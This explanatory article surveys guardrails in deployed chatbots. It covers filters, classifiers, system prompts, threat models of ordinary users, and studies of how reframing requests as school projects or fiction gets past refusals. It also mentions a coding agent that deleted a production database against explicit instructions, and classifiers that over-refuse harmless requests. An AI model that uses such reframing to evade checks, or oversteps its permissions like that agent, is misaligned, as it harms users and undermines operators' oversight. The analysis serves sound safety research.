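# Hard and soft guardrails in deployed language models, and how they fare against ordinary users

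## What a guardrail is, and what makes one hard or soft

Guardrails are measures in a deployed AI system meant to keep it from producing harmful answers, keep such answers from reaching the user, or keep the user from acting on them. Most of these systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage one word or word fragment at a time. Hard guardrails withhold content, while soft guardrails provide some or all of it and try to influence what the user does with it. For example, a chatbot that declines to name a dose is applying a hard guardrail, and one that names the dose but advises the user to see a pharmacist is applying a soft one.

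### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A message typed into a chat window passes through several parts, which different companies may have built, although they appear to the user as a single machine.

The trained model at the centre of the system assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) at each step. The system then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Developers also train the model on examples of good and bad conduct, from which it learns a tendency to decline certain requests, called a learned refusal.

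The operator, meaning the company that offers the chatbot to the public, then writes a system prompt. The model receives these instructions before the user's message, and the user normally never sees them. A pharmacy chain might tell the model to answer only questions about the chain's products and to recommend a pharmacist for anything else. The model takes these instructions into account as it does other text, but nothing in the mechanism compels it to obey them.

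The operator can place checks around the model, using filters that are either rules or separate classifiers running outside the main model. A request check screens the user's message before it reaches the model, and an answer check screens the model's text before it reaches the user. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reproduces screenshots from July 2024 in which an answer check, an extra layer on top of the model, causes the web versions of Copilot and Gemini to refuse a question about elections.

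The last part is the interface, the web page or app. It can display a permanent notice, add a helpline link or require an extra click before showing something, regardless of what the model has written.

Researchers disagree about how many of these parts count as guardrails. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in the request, the answer or both and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) narrows this to a function G that turns the model's output y into what the user sees, y′ = G(y), under a policy that gives each text a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject or suppress). The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) uses a wider definition and describes guardrails as working mostly through system prompts. The narrow definitions are convenient for engineers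 who want to measure a filter separately from the model. But they leave out the model's own refusals and its advice to see a doctor, which are much of what a person with a health question encounters, so the wide definition is more useful for judging how a chatbot treats its users.

### Defining hard and soft by what happens to the content

A hard guardrail withholds the content when it is triggered, by blocking it, replacing it or having the model refuse to write it. A soft guardrail delivers some or all of the content and is meant to change what the user does with it, by warning them, referring them elsewhere or adding friction (any small obstacle that slows the user down).

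Social media research drew the same line some years earlier. *I Won the Election!* (2021), a study of Twitter's warning labels, counts the removal of posts or accounts as hard moderation, and labels or reduced visibility as soft. *SoK* (2022), a review of content moderation, covers the borderline case of the quarantine page, which hides a post or community behind a warning that the reader must click through, and classes it as soft. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's guardrail is soft, regardless of how sternly it is worded, if the user only has to click through it to get the answer.

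In other cases, whether a guardrail is hard or soft depends on what the user sees. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, note that when a guardrail judges an answer unsafe, it may block it outright or issue a preset warning. The guardrail is hard if the warning replaces the answer, even though the user sees what looks like friendly advice, and soft if the warning appears above the answer. A reply that explains in general terms how a drug works, but omits the dose and refers the user to a pharmacist, is a refusal on the dose and a soft guardrail on the rest.

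### Two other uses of the same words

Writers on guardrails also use "hard" and "soft" in two ways that have nothing to do with whether the user gets the answer.

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard guardrail as one that gives a yes-or-no verdict and a soft guardrail as one that gives a probability. But a single device can do both. The guard model in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a separate language model that screens content, outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" with a confidence score derived from the probability of the first token it produces. Anyone can also turn a score into a verdict by setting a threshold and acting on scores above it.

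The other usage contrasts a rule that a program enforces with a judgement or instruction that may fail. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls enforcement hard when it is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result, and soft when it relies on a machine-learning model and is therefore probabilistic. The softest kind is what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the operator writes a rule into the system prompt and hopes the model follows it. In one of her examples, a coding agent had been told explicitly to change nothing but still deleted a company's production database, which an access permission would have prevented.

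*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined programs that call a language model and found that for 67% of the constraints in the prompt phase, the program instructs the model to comply but never checks that it did. These include 268 constraints on form, such as the maximum length of a list, that ordinary code could have checked. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two coding tools under a limit of 30 iterations per phase. The tool that stated the limit only in its prompts often exceeded it, once reaching 67 iterations, while the tool that enforced it in code never did. The tools also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but code that stops a phase after 30 iterations does prevent it from exceeding the limit.

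Operators can't simply enforce everything in code because, as Baracaldo points out, code needs a concrete rule. A program can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but "prevent hateful speech" calls for a trained classifier, which will make some errors. "Give no harmful medical advice" does too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a further limit for a model that can produce any finite string of text. A perfect guard program, which blocks every forbidden text and allows all others, is possible exactly when an algorithm can tell in every case whether a text breaks the rules. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible texts. The theorem gives no error rate, and an imperfect guardrail may still work very well in practice, but calling a guardrail "hard" does not mean it is infallible.

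We can distinguish the different senses of "hard" and "soft" by asking separately what a guardrail does to the content and how it determines when to fire.

| | Decides by fixed rule | Decides by statistical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | A forbidden-word list that suppresses the answer | A classifier that withholds an answer once its risk score passes a threshold; a learned refusal |
| Discourages | A program that puts the same warning under every answer naming a medicine | A disclaimer that the model adds when it has learned to; highlighting of words the model was unsure about |

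The classifier that blocks is hard by outcome but soft in Baracaldo's sense, because it can misjudge. The automatic warning is soft by outcome but hard in her sense, because the program attaches it every time. The rows matter first to the user, because they determine whether the answer arrives at all. The columns affect how often the guardrail fires when it should and whether a change of wording can make it fail.

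### Three guardrails in a drug-safety system

Hakim and colleagues describe all three guardrails in their system in enough detail to follow. The system is designed for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects that drug companies must do after their products go on sale. These companies receive reports from doctors and patients around the world. Hakim and colleagues trained a language model to turn Japanese case reports from the database of GSK, which paid for the study, into English narratives for safety specialists.

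The model, mt5-xl, made enough errors that its output needed checking. When experts reviewed 210 of its translations, they found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 127 (60%) and judged only 73 (35%) clinically accurate. The model was small and belonged to an earlier generation, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems. The design of the checks is more relevant today.

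The first check in the pipeline examines the incoming document before any translation. The system converts the document into a list of numbers that represents its content (an embedding) and scores it by its distance from the nearest case reports in the training data. A high score means that the document looks unlike those reports. For the test, the team mixed case reports with 25 documents that did not belong, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The score separated these outsiders from genuine reports that were not in the training data with an AUROC of 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen outsider scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine report 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is decent for a screening tool, but the test was very small. Because the score is based on the document before translation, it measures how unfamiliar the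 document is, not whether the translation that follows is right.

Hakim and colleagues call this guardrail soft because its output is a matter of degree. They also write that the system can use the score to discard a submission automatically or to flag it for review. Judged by outcome, then, the guardrail is hard if operators set it to discard submissions and soft if they set it to flag them.

Their hard guardrail compares the drug names in the Japanese source with those in the English translation. It searches both texts for terms from two dictionaries, GSK's own list of drugs and a standard medical vocabulary for side effects, and pairs up the matches, treating a brand name and its generic equivalent as the same drug. If a name in one text has no partner in the other, the case leaves the normal process to be corrected by software or by a person. The check is meant to rule out a "never event",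 a term from hospital safety for an error so serious and preventable that it should not occur at all. Here, that error is a drug that the model made up and wrote into a patient's report.

In a random sample of 20 of the reviewed cases, the check caught every invented drug name that the human experts had marked. Twenty cases are too few to show that it never misses one. Even if each case had contained exactly one invented name, a perfect score would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a check that misses about 14% of them. The better argument for the check is that a correctly spelled name that is in the dictionary but has no counterpart in the source must trigger the rule, however confident the model is.

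The check can miss errors in drug names because it does not recognise misspellings. If the translation misspells a drug throughout, the name in the source has no match and the check still trips. But if the translation spells it correctly once and wrongly elsewhere, the correct mention satisfies the rule and the error goes through. The check would also miss an added name that is in neither dictionary. And since the rule compares only names, a translation can list the right drugs, get the patient's outcome wrong and still pass. With side effects, the check instead found many unmatched terms even in the human translations, which the team suggests may be because people describe side effects in so many ordinary words.

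The remaining guardrail is soft both in Hakim's sense and by outcome, because it delivers the translation and highlights the doubtful parts. At each step, it takes the probabilities the model assigned to all possible next tokens and computes their entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it across many. The reviewer sees the most uncertain tokens in three shades of red.

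When the team averaged the entropy over each case, the clinically accurate translations had higher scores than the inaccurate ones (adjusted p = 0.0031), meaning the model was on average more confident where it was wrong. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive and suggest misplaced confidence as the cause, though they still regard the score as a useful if subtle signal. That seems generous. An average over a whole case does not prove that the highlighted words are the wrong ones to check, but a reviewer would have had no good reason to trust unmarked text, because the method cannot detect errors the model makes with confidence.

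Hakim and colleagues published the work as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* in the journal *Scientific Reports* in July 2025. Later writers have treated it more as a framework than as proof of performance, and *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes it as a position paper. "Semantic entropy", described in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, is now a better candidate for the uncertainty score. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much the groups disagree. This has consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence, but the model has to generate every answer several times.

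Fixed rules have performed well. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a February 2026 review of 21 medical systems that combine language models with explicit rules, reports the strongest safety results for those using deterministic logic. One reached 99.5% accuracy, against 82.6% for its baseline. These results come from single studies on different and rather narrow tasks, so the ranking is rough. But in these tasks, as in the drug-name check, someone could define a wrong answer in advance. The users of Hakim's system were also professionals who wanted correct translations and were not trying to get around the checks.

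### One medication question, from keyboard to screen

In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) asked a small medical model whether it is safe to take warfarin, a blood thinner, with the painkiller ibuprofen. He ran the model on his own computer, with no filters around it. The model replied that the combination is "generally not safe" without consulting a doctor first. That reply is medically sound, but under Google's documentation the model is not supposed to give verdicts on drug combinations in a clinician's place. The model gave the prohibited verdict and attached a referral to a doctor, so the referral was a soft guardrail, and there was no sign of a hard one.

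In a full chatbot, more guardrails would apply to the question. Before the user types anything, the interface can display a standing notice that the chatbot is no substitute for a doctor. The system can first stop the question when it checks the request. An operator could have this check intercept every message that names two medicines and return a fixed suggestion to ask a pharmacist, so the model would never see the question.

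If the question gets through, the model receives it along with the system prompt. There, the operator may have told the model to decline such questions, or allowed it to answer them as long as it adds a referral. Either instruction works only if the model follows it. Training also influences whether the model answers. The model may refuse, which stops the content, or give a verdict with advice attached, which only warns the user.

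The check on the answer is the last place where the system can withhold the verdict. A rule could look up the two drugs in a table of known interactions and suppress any reply that contradicts it. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes an online pharmacy system that does something similar with dosing directions. If the model extracts the verb "apply" for a tablet whose catalogue entry has "take", the system makes no suggestion. The operator could also use the interaction table for a softer check that lets the reply through with a warning on top.

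Once the text is on the screen, the interface can still show a pharmacist's phone number next to it, but the reader decides whether to take the ibuprofen.

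## The ordinary user as a threat model

Whether the guardrails around the warfarin question are good enough depends on who might try to get past them. Security engineers describe that person with a threat model, which states what they want from the system, what they know about it, which parts of it they can reach, how often they can try, and whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The last item matters more for a chatbot than for a lock, because someone who gets past a guardrail may still get a wrong answer.

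An ordinary user types into the normal chat interface, has no technical knowledge of the model, and rephrases or repeats requests in everyday language. An expert attacker, whether a person or a program, searches systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards and has the skill, time or computing power to keep going.

| | Ordinary user | Expert attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | An answer to a question of their own, which may or may not be harmful | A method that defeats the safeguards, preferably on many requests |
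| Knowledge | Everyday experience of chatbots, and whatever a refusal gives away | Published attack techniques, and often how the filters and training work |
| Access | The chat window of one or more public chatbots | The same, plus programming interfaces and, for open models, the model itself |
| Number of attempts | A few, or dozens in a long conversation | Hours of skilled work, or thousands of automated attempts |
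| Ability to judge the answer | Usually low outside their own field | High with a subject specialist on the team; otherwise a program scores the answers |

Wang, Ji and colleagues, in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, write the expert's task as a search. Let P be a prompt, R the model's response (which varies from run to run), G a harmful objective and JUDGE a program that returns True when R meets G. The attacker wants the prompt that comes closest to

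sup over P of Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True],

which is the highest probability of a harmful answer that any text at all could reach, and refines prompts step by step to get there. An ordinary user tries the few wordings that come to mind and stops when an answer looks right or patience runs out.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts took 10 minutes to find an attack that worked across biological misuse requests on one leading system, and over 7 hours on another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it did not measure this. However, an ordinary user who comes across an attack online can paste it in without understanding it, and the 10-minute attack used a vulnerability that was already public.

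### Four kinds of ordinary user

The most common case is probably the person who asks in good faith. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together isn't trying to get around the guardrail, so if the chatbot gives harmful advice, the guardrail has failed without an attack. This person also has no reason to distrust the answer, and misses out on useful information if the chatbot refuses a question it should have answered.

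A person in distress may seek content in order to harm themselves. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Most of them were presumably in no danger, but people who are in danger may not say so plainly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a research review for the American helpline Crisis Text Line, finds that chatbots do much worse when a user discloses risk indirectly or bit by bit. The guardrail has to protect the same person from whom it withholds the content, so a bare refusal is not enough.

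Curious or insistent users have usually been refused already. They ask again more firmly, or reframe the request by giving it a context that makes it look legitimate, such as study or fiction. The context may be true, since students do write essays about poisons. What these users obtain may do little harm, but they are the most likely to find a wording that gets past the refusal and share it.

Some users mean harm but have no skill. The risk they pose depends on how much the chatbot adds to an ordinary web search and whether they could carry out what it tells them. A guardrail can be worth having against these users even if it only slows them down or leaves them with a partial answer.

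All four can type the same sentence, which makes guardrails hard to design. A guardrail's only input is the text and perhaps the conversation before it, so any judgment about who is typing or why is a guess.

### Repeated attempts and millions of users

Suppose that a guardrail fails with probability p each time someone makes a prohibited request, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The guardrail holds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it fails at least once is therefore

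1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2% and n = 10, this comes to about 18%. After 35 attempts the user is more likely than not to have succeeded. That is a lot of attempts, but a user could plausibly make them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which novices with access to chatbots sent an average of 23 prompts a day, although they were asking for help with their work, not trying to get past a guardrail.

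A service's expected number of failures is the number of users times the attempts per user times the failure rate per attempt. If a million people make ten such attempts each, a 2% failure rate produces 200,000 failures, and a 0.1% rate still produces 10,000. These figures are illustrative, but at that scale a guardrail can look excellent to a tester with a hundred prompts and still fail many times a day.

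The population formula holds whether or not attempts are independent, because expected values add either way, as long as p is the average failure rate over the attempts people actually make. But the number of users affected depends on how the failures are linked. The 200,000 failures would fall on about 183,000 users if attempts were independent, but on 20,000 if they all occurred in conversations where the guardrail failed on all ten attempts.

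Attempts are not independent in practice, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. A keyword filter gives the same result for the same message every time, so repeating a blocked message doesn't help the user. A model may likewise recognise some requests more easily than others. In the extreme case, it always answers 2% of prohibited questions and never answers the rest. The average failure rate is still 2%, but a user who asks a prohibited question chosen at random ten times succeeds with probability 2%, not the 18% the formula predicts.

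In a long conversation, this calculation can badly understate the risk of failure. The model reads the earlier messages along with the new one, so each attempt changes the conditions for the next. In a statement quoted in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". Suppose that p, the chance of failure on a given attempt, starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points with every attempt, reaching 20% on the tenth. The chance of at least one failure would then be 69%. The sources here include no such curve for a commercial chatbot, but Zuromski and colleagues cite one test in which unsafe content increased as the conversation went on.

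Users and operators also react to each other. A refusal suggests to the user that the wording was the problem, so the next attempt is an adjustment of the last one, not an independent try. The operator can respond with a session-level guardrail, which judges the whole conversation and can treat the tenth attempt as more suspicious than the first. An expert interviewed in Harvard's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) suggests something similar for people who keep trying different angles related to suicide, which "could prompt a different kind of flag". When someone posts a wording that works, p jumps for everyone who copies it, until the company fixes the gap.

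### What happened when researchers recruited novices

There is little direct evidence on non-experts, and the two large studies from 2026 both cover biology. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They worked on eight sets of hard biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

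The team also reports that 89.6% of the participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", and concludes that the safeguards hardly impeded them. The abstract goes further and says that most participants reported little difficulty, but the team inferred the figure mainly from participants' written answers, using language models and text matching. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another model may not have mentioned it. The same analysis found no significant difference in refusals between people who had models and people who had none, so either refusals were rare or the written answers are a poor record of them.

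Not all the participants were ordinary users. Some had experience in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models, and they used the models through a research tool that may not have had every guardrail of the public apps. The study does show that people with little background in biology can work on sensitive problems for hours without safeguards hindering them enough to show clearly in the results. It doesn't report how often guardrails let through requests they should have stopped.

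Novices using models often couldn't judge the answers they got. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, since a refusal is easy to recognise and sends a determined user elsewhere. Answering this way would be a terrible policy for someone asking in good faith about a medicine, who couldn't recognise a wrong answer either.

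Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The group with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

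The companies' safety classifiers were off in this trial, so its results can't show whether guardrails work. The trial does show that a novice who gets every answer may still fail in the lab. This limits what anyone can conclude from a compliance rate, the share of test requests for which a system supplies the prohibited content. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to every subject, since a reader can act on bad advice about a medicine immediately and can post health disinformation unedited. The models in both studies are also more than a year old, and stronger ones have replaced them.

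An older experiment, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), came closer to comparing lay and skilled users directly. It had 92 people try to write prompts that would defeat ChatGPT's safeguards. The researchers divided them into novices and experts and let half of each group use ChatGPT to help write the prompts. The participants rated their own expertise, all of them had used ChatGPT before, and the systems of that time have since been replaced, so the experiment is now more useful as a design to repeat than as a measure of risk.

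### What lay tests and expert tests say about each other

Buskila tested the small medical model with wordings that need no technical skill, and calls the result a strict lower bound on what a more capable adversary could achieve. That is right in principle, because an expert can type anything a layperson can, so the best result over everyday wordings can't exceed the best result over all possible texts. Zhang's study is consistent with this. Models working alone often outscored novices using them, which means the novices left much of the models' ability unused.

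However, this bound applies to what an expert *could* obtain from the same system. A particular expert test may well report less, because more elaborate requests don't always work better. In Buskila's data, an appeal to a doctor's authority lowered compliance on drug-interaction questions from 87% to 51%, so an attacker who relied on it would have done worse than a patient who just asked. This test also left out filters, which could lower the figures for both laypeople and experts.

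A system hardened against experts may still be unsafe with ordinary users, because experts and defences both concentrate on a few catastrophic subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the UK institute's testing, contrasts 5 hours of work to obtain biological misuse content with 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI explains that some safeguards, such as an additional monitoring model, may cover only one category of request. Even within a category, its testers found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any attack.

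Some evidence supports the inference when the subjects are the same. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared specialists' attacks with random combinations of the same techniques. The specialists' attacks did better on every model. But on the two most susceptible models, Grok and Gemini, both approaches tended to do well or badly for the same pairings of model and subject (a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten pairings). So experts seem to improve attacks on existing weak points more than they find new ones, and fixing what they find should help against cruder attempts too. Ten pairings is a small sample, though, and ordinary users, such as a worried parent, don't type random combinations of known attack techniques.

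Expert tests also tend to measure how long it takes to break a system once. For good-faith users, the important measure is how often the system gives harmful advice when nobody is trying to break it. A chatbot could withstand a working day of attacks by pathogen specialists and still tell someone with chest pain to wait until morning.

### Do real users reframe their requests?

Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), the group classed more than half of the chatbot's 1,200 responses as dangerous. In some cases the researchers got past its reluctance by saying that the request was for a school project. An Associated Press story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, paraphrases Ryan McBain, a RAND policy researcher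 who led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, as saying that this kind of trickery is unlikely in most real-world interactions. He would rather set standards for what chatbots tell people who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Zuromski and colleagues view such reframing differently. They discuss a test in which users first disclosed a risk and then recast their questions as hypothetical or academic, and they write that these shifts mirror how users might naturally redirect a conversation. This seems plausible, since a frightened person may say they are "asking for a friend" out of embarrassment, without thinking about the chatbot's rules. The reframing could still affect the model in the same way as a deliberate trick.

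Neither side has the data to settle how often this happens. Zuromski and colleagues note that none of the evaluations they reviewed had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. McBain's claim is only about *most* interactions, which leaves room for a large number of reframed requests. If one user in a thousand reframes a prohibited request once, a service with 100 million users receives 100,000 such attempts, and a 20% failure rate would produce 20,000 failures. McBain has a good case for prioritizing plain requests from people in distress, but not for leaving reframed requests out of the tests.

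### Foreseeable misuse in product safety law

The legal counterpart of this threat model is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the European Union's machinery rules, the term means using a machine in a way that isn't intended in its instructions but may result from readily predictable human behaviour. Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines it similarly, as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk under the Act merely because people ask it about their health, so this duty doesn't apply to every product that gives medical answers.

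The test is whether the company could predict the behaviour, whatever its own instructions say. For example, a company could still foresee medical questions that its terms of service forbid. The machinery rules also require designers to first remove a hazard as far as they can, then add protection against what remains, and only then warn users about the rest. If this order were applied to chatbots by analogy, it would be hard to justify relying on a warning where a company could have withheld the dangerous content with little effect on other users.

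Most of what ordinary users do clearly counts as readily predictable behaviour. They ask about their medicines, repeat a question after a refusal and say that it is for school. Deliberate harm is less clear-cut, because a court may put much of the responsibility on the person who chose to cause it, even if someone was bound to do so. An attack that took a specialist seven hours to develop is harder to predict, at least until someone publishes it and others copy it.

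Rare misuse can still be foreseeable. A company that has read published tests of the school-project framing will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that kind of misuse. How often the misuse happens matters when a company or a court weighs how much protection is reasonable.

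## Filters that block requests and answers

An operator that foresees dangerous questions can put a filter around the model rather than rely on the model alone to decline them. The filter can still stop an answer when the model fails to refuse as trained, and the operator can adjust or replace the filter without retraining the model.

### From text to verdict

Most filters give a piece of text a score, such as an estimated probability that it breaks a rule, and block the text if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a small filter from Google, and set it to block every request it scored above 0.5.

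A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Suppose a filter gives a score of 0.9 to a request for help with poisoning someone, 0.6 to a student's toxicology question, and 0.4 to a question from a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets. A threshold of 0.7 blocks only the poisoning request, while 0.5 also blocks the student's question. A threshold of 0.3 blocks all three, including the question from the parent, who may need an answer within minutes. If the filter gave the parent's question and the poisoning request the same score, no threshold could block one and allow the other.

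When a filter fires, the system can block the message or, as Wang, Ji and colleagues describe in *SoK*, replace the answer with a stock apology. It can also have the model write a new answer, or pass the request to a fallback model, such as a less capable one or one with stricter training. These last two options also withhold the original answer, but may give the user something useful instead. They take longer, and the new answer may need its own check.

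### Four ways to build a filter

The simplest filters are lists of words and patterns. They are fast, and an operator can tell exactly why one fired. But the word "overdose" appears both in requests for a lethal amount and in calls for help, and a harmful request in professional language may contain no listed word. Another early type of rule measures how improbable the text is as language. According to *SoK*, this works only against attacks that add unreadable strings of characters, so it would not catch harmful requests from ordinary users, who write readable sentences.

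A trained classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, so it can respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. Many of these classifiers are now small language models. One version of Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, has about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it small enough to run on every message.

An operator can also use a general language model as a judge, by giving it the text and a set of written rules and asking whether the text breaks them. This needs no training data, and the operator can change the policy by editing the rules. But each check usually takes longer and costs more than with a small classifier.

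The remaining option is for the operator to send the text to a provider's moderation service, such as OpenAI's, where a classifier checks it for harmful content. The operator doesn't have to run a filter, but the provider decides which kinds of harm to look for, and these may not include bad medical advice.

### Checking the request or the answer

A request check can stop a prohibited question before the model uses any computing power on it, and it can take the user's stated purpose into account. But it has to judge the question without the model's reply, so it can't catch a dangerous wrong answer to an innocent question, such as one about taking warfarin with ibuprofen. It may also block a question that the model would have handled well.

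An answer filter checks the text that the user would read. If someone recasts a prohibited question about a dose as fiction, the request may look harmless, but the answer still contains the dose. The filter may also need the question, because "Yes, that's fine" can be good or terrible advice depending on what the user asked. Answer filters therefore usually receive both.

Filters that check answers also have a timing problem, because chatbots display text as the model writes it. A filter that waits for the complete answer delays the response, while one that checks the text as it appears may not block the harmful part until the user has read it.

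OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution for high-risk uses. While the model is writing, "activation classifiers" monitor patterns in its activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. An operator that rents a model from another company can't normally build these classifiers because they require access to the model's activations.

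### One answer check in GOV.UK Chat

*Output guardrails*, a published decision record from July 2024, explains how the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, chose its filter. Testers who deliberately tried to make the chatbot misbehave had exposed problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the model's instructions, so the team decided to check every answer after the model had written it.

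The team considered three designs. Calling a language model separately for each rule would be transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. A single call covering all the rules would be faster and cheaper, but harder to inspect and more likely to fail because its prompt would be long and complicated. A specially trained model might be more accurate, but would need a large set of examples and later retraining. The team chose the single call, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

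The single call had shown good accuracy in tests, but the team also had a deadline for a live pilot. According to the record, the team would have no evidence for comparing the two approaches because it would not train a special model. The record also does not establish whether the order of the rules in the prompt affects the verdict.

The team also chose to show users one general message when the filter blocked an answer, rather than name the rule the answer broke. Naming the rule would help a good-faith user rephrase a harmless question, but it would also help someone else rephrase a request to get past the filter.

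The record emphasizes false positives because they would restrict what the chatbot could do. It describes missed harmful answers as acceptable in a closed pilot. That is reasonable with a small group of invited users, but the argument doesn't apply to a public launch. GPT-4o is also long out of date, so the record is now more useful for its reasoning than for choosing a judge.

### Layered filters at OpenAI and Anthropic

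The largest developers now combine several filters. In GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained by OpenAI to reason about the company's safety rules, classifies the response by type of risk and blocks it if the risk is high. The first stage can be crude because it only decides which conversations the second model reviews.

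OpenAI also acts against accounts that repeatedly come close to breaking its rules. It may monitor them more closely, apply stricter blocking, or suspend them. This lets the company respond to repeated attempts that no single message would reveal. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", since legitimate researchers can produce the same pattern.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra together with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But it also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. SecureBio counted both blocks and replies that didn't really answer the question as refusals, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from the filters.

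Both companies make exceptions for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to approved people and organisations. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI has similar programmes. It reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write programs that demonstrate a security flaw under standard access, compared with 92% under the access given to vetted defenders.

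A filter can't verify a user's claim to be a toxicologist. A vetting programme checks the claim outside the chat, which lets the system be strict with everyone else, but unvetted students and nurses then face more false positives. Anthropic says that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", although less often than Fable 5's did at launch. OpenAI likewise warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, even work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity.

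These filters are a poor guide to how well a chatbot handles everyday medical questions, because they target a different kind of harm. OpenAI worries less about one biological answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. But a single answer about a medicine can harm a patient, so operators of health chatbots may need their own filters. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 consistently does better on safety measures with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site than through the bare API, and Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards.

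### MEDHARM, a test of dangerous medical requests

Li and colleagues published MEDHARM in June 2026 to test models and filters on medical requests that could lead to physical harm. It has 1,100 queries, 110 in each of 10 categories: slow poisoning, covert poisoning, deliberate overdose, lethal drug interactions, suicide and euthanasia, drug abuse, sexual assault, harm to pregnant women and fetuses, chemical and biological weapons, and anaesthesia for illegal organ harvesting. Language models drafted the queries, and reviewers with a medical background rewrote or discarded them over several rounds.

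Some MEDHARM queries are blunt, some use fiction or role-play, and about 40% are framed as professional or forensic questions. An ordinary user could write many of them, although their subjects are far more extreme than those of most health questions. MEDHARM is therefore better evidence about users who mean harm, or are in danger of harming themselves, than about patients asking in good faith.

The team ran all the queries on 15 models. Its main measure, the unsafe response rate, is the share of queries that drew any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. A stricter measure counts only concrete, step-by-step help.

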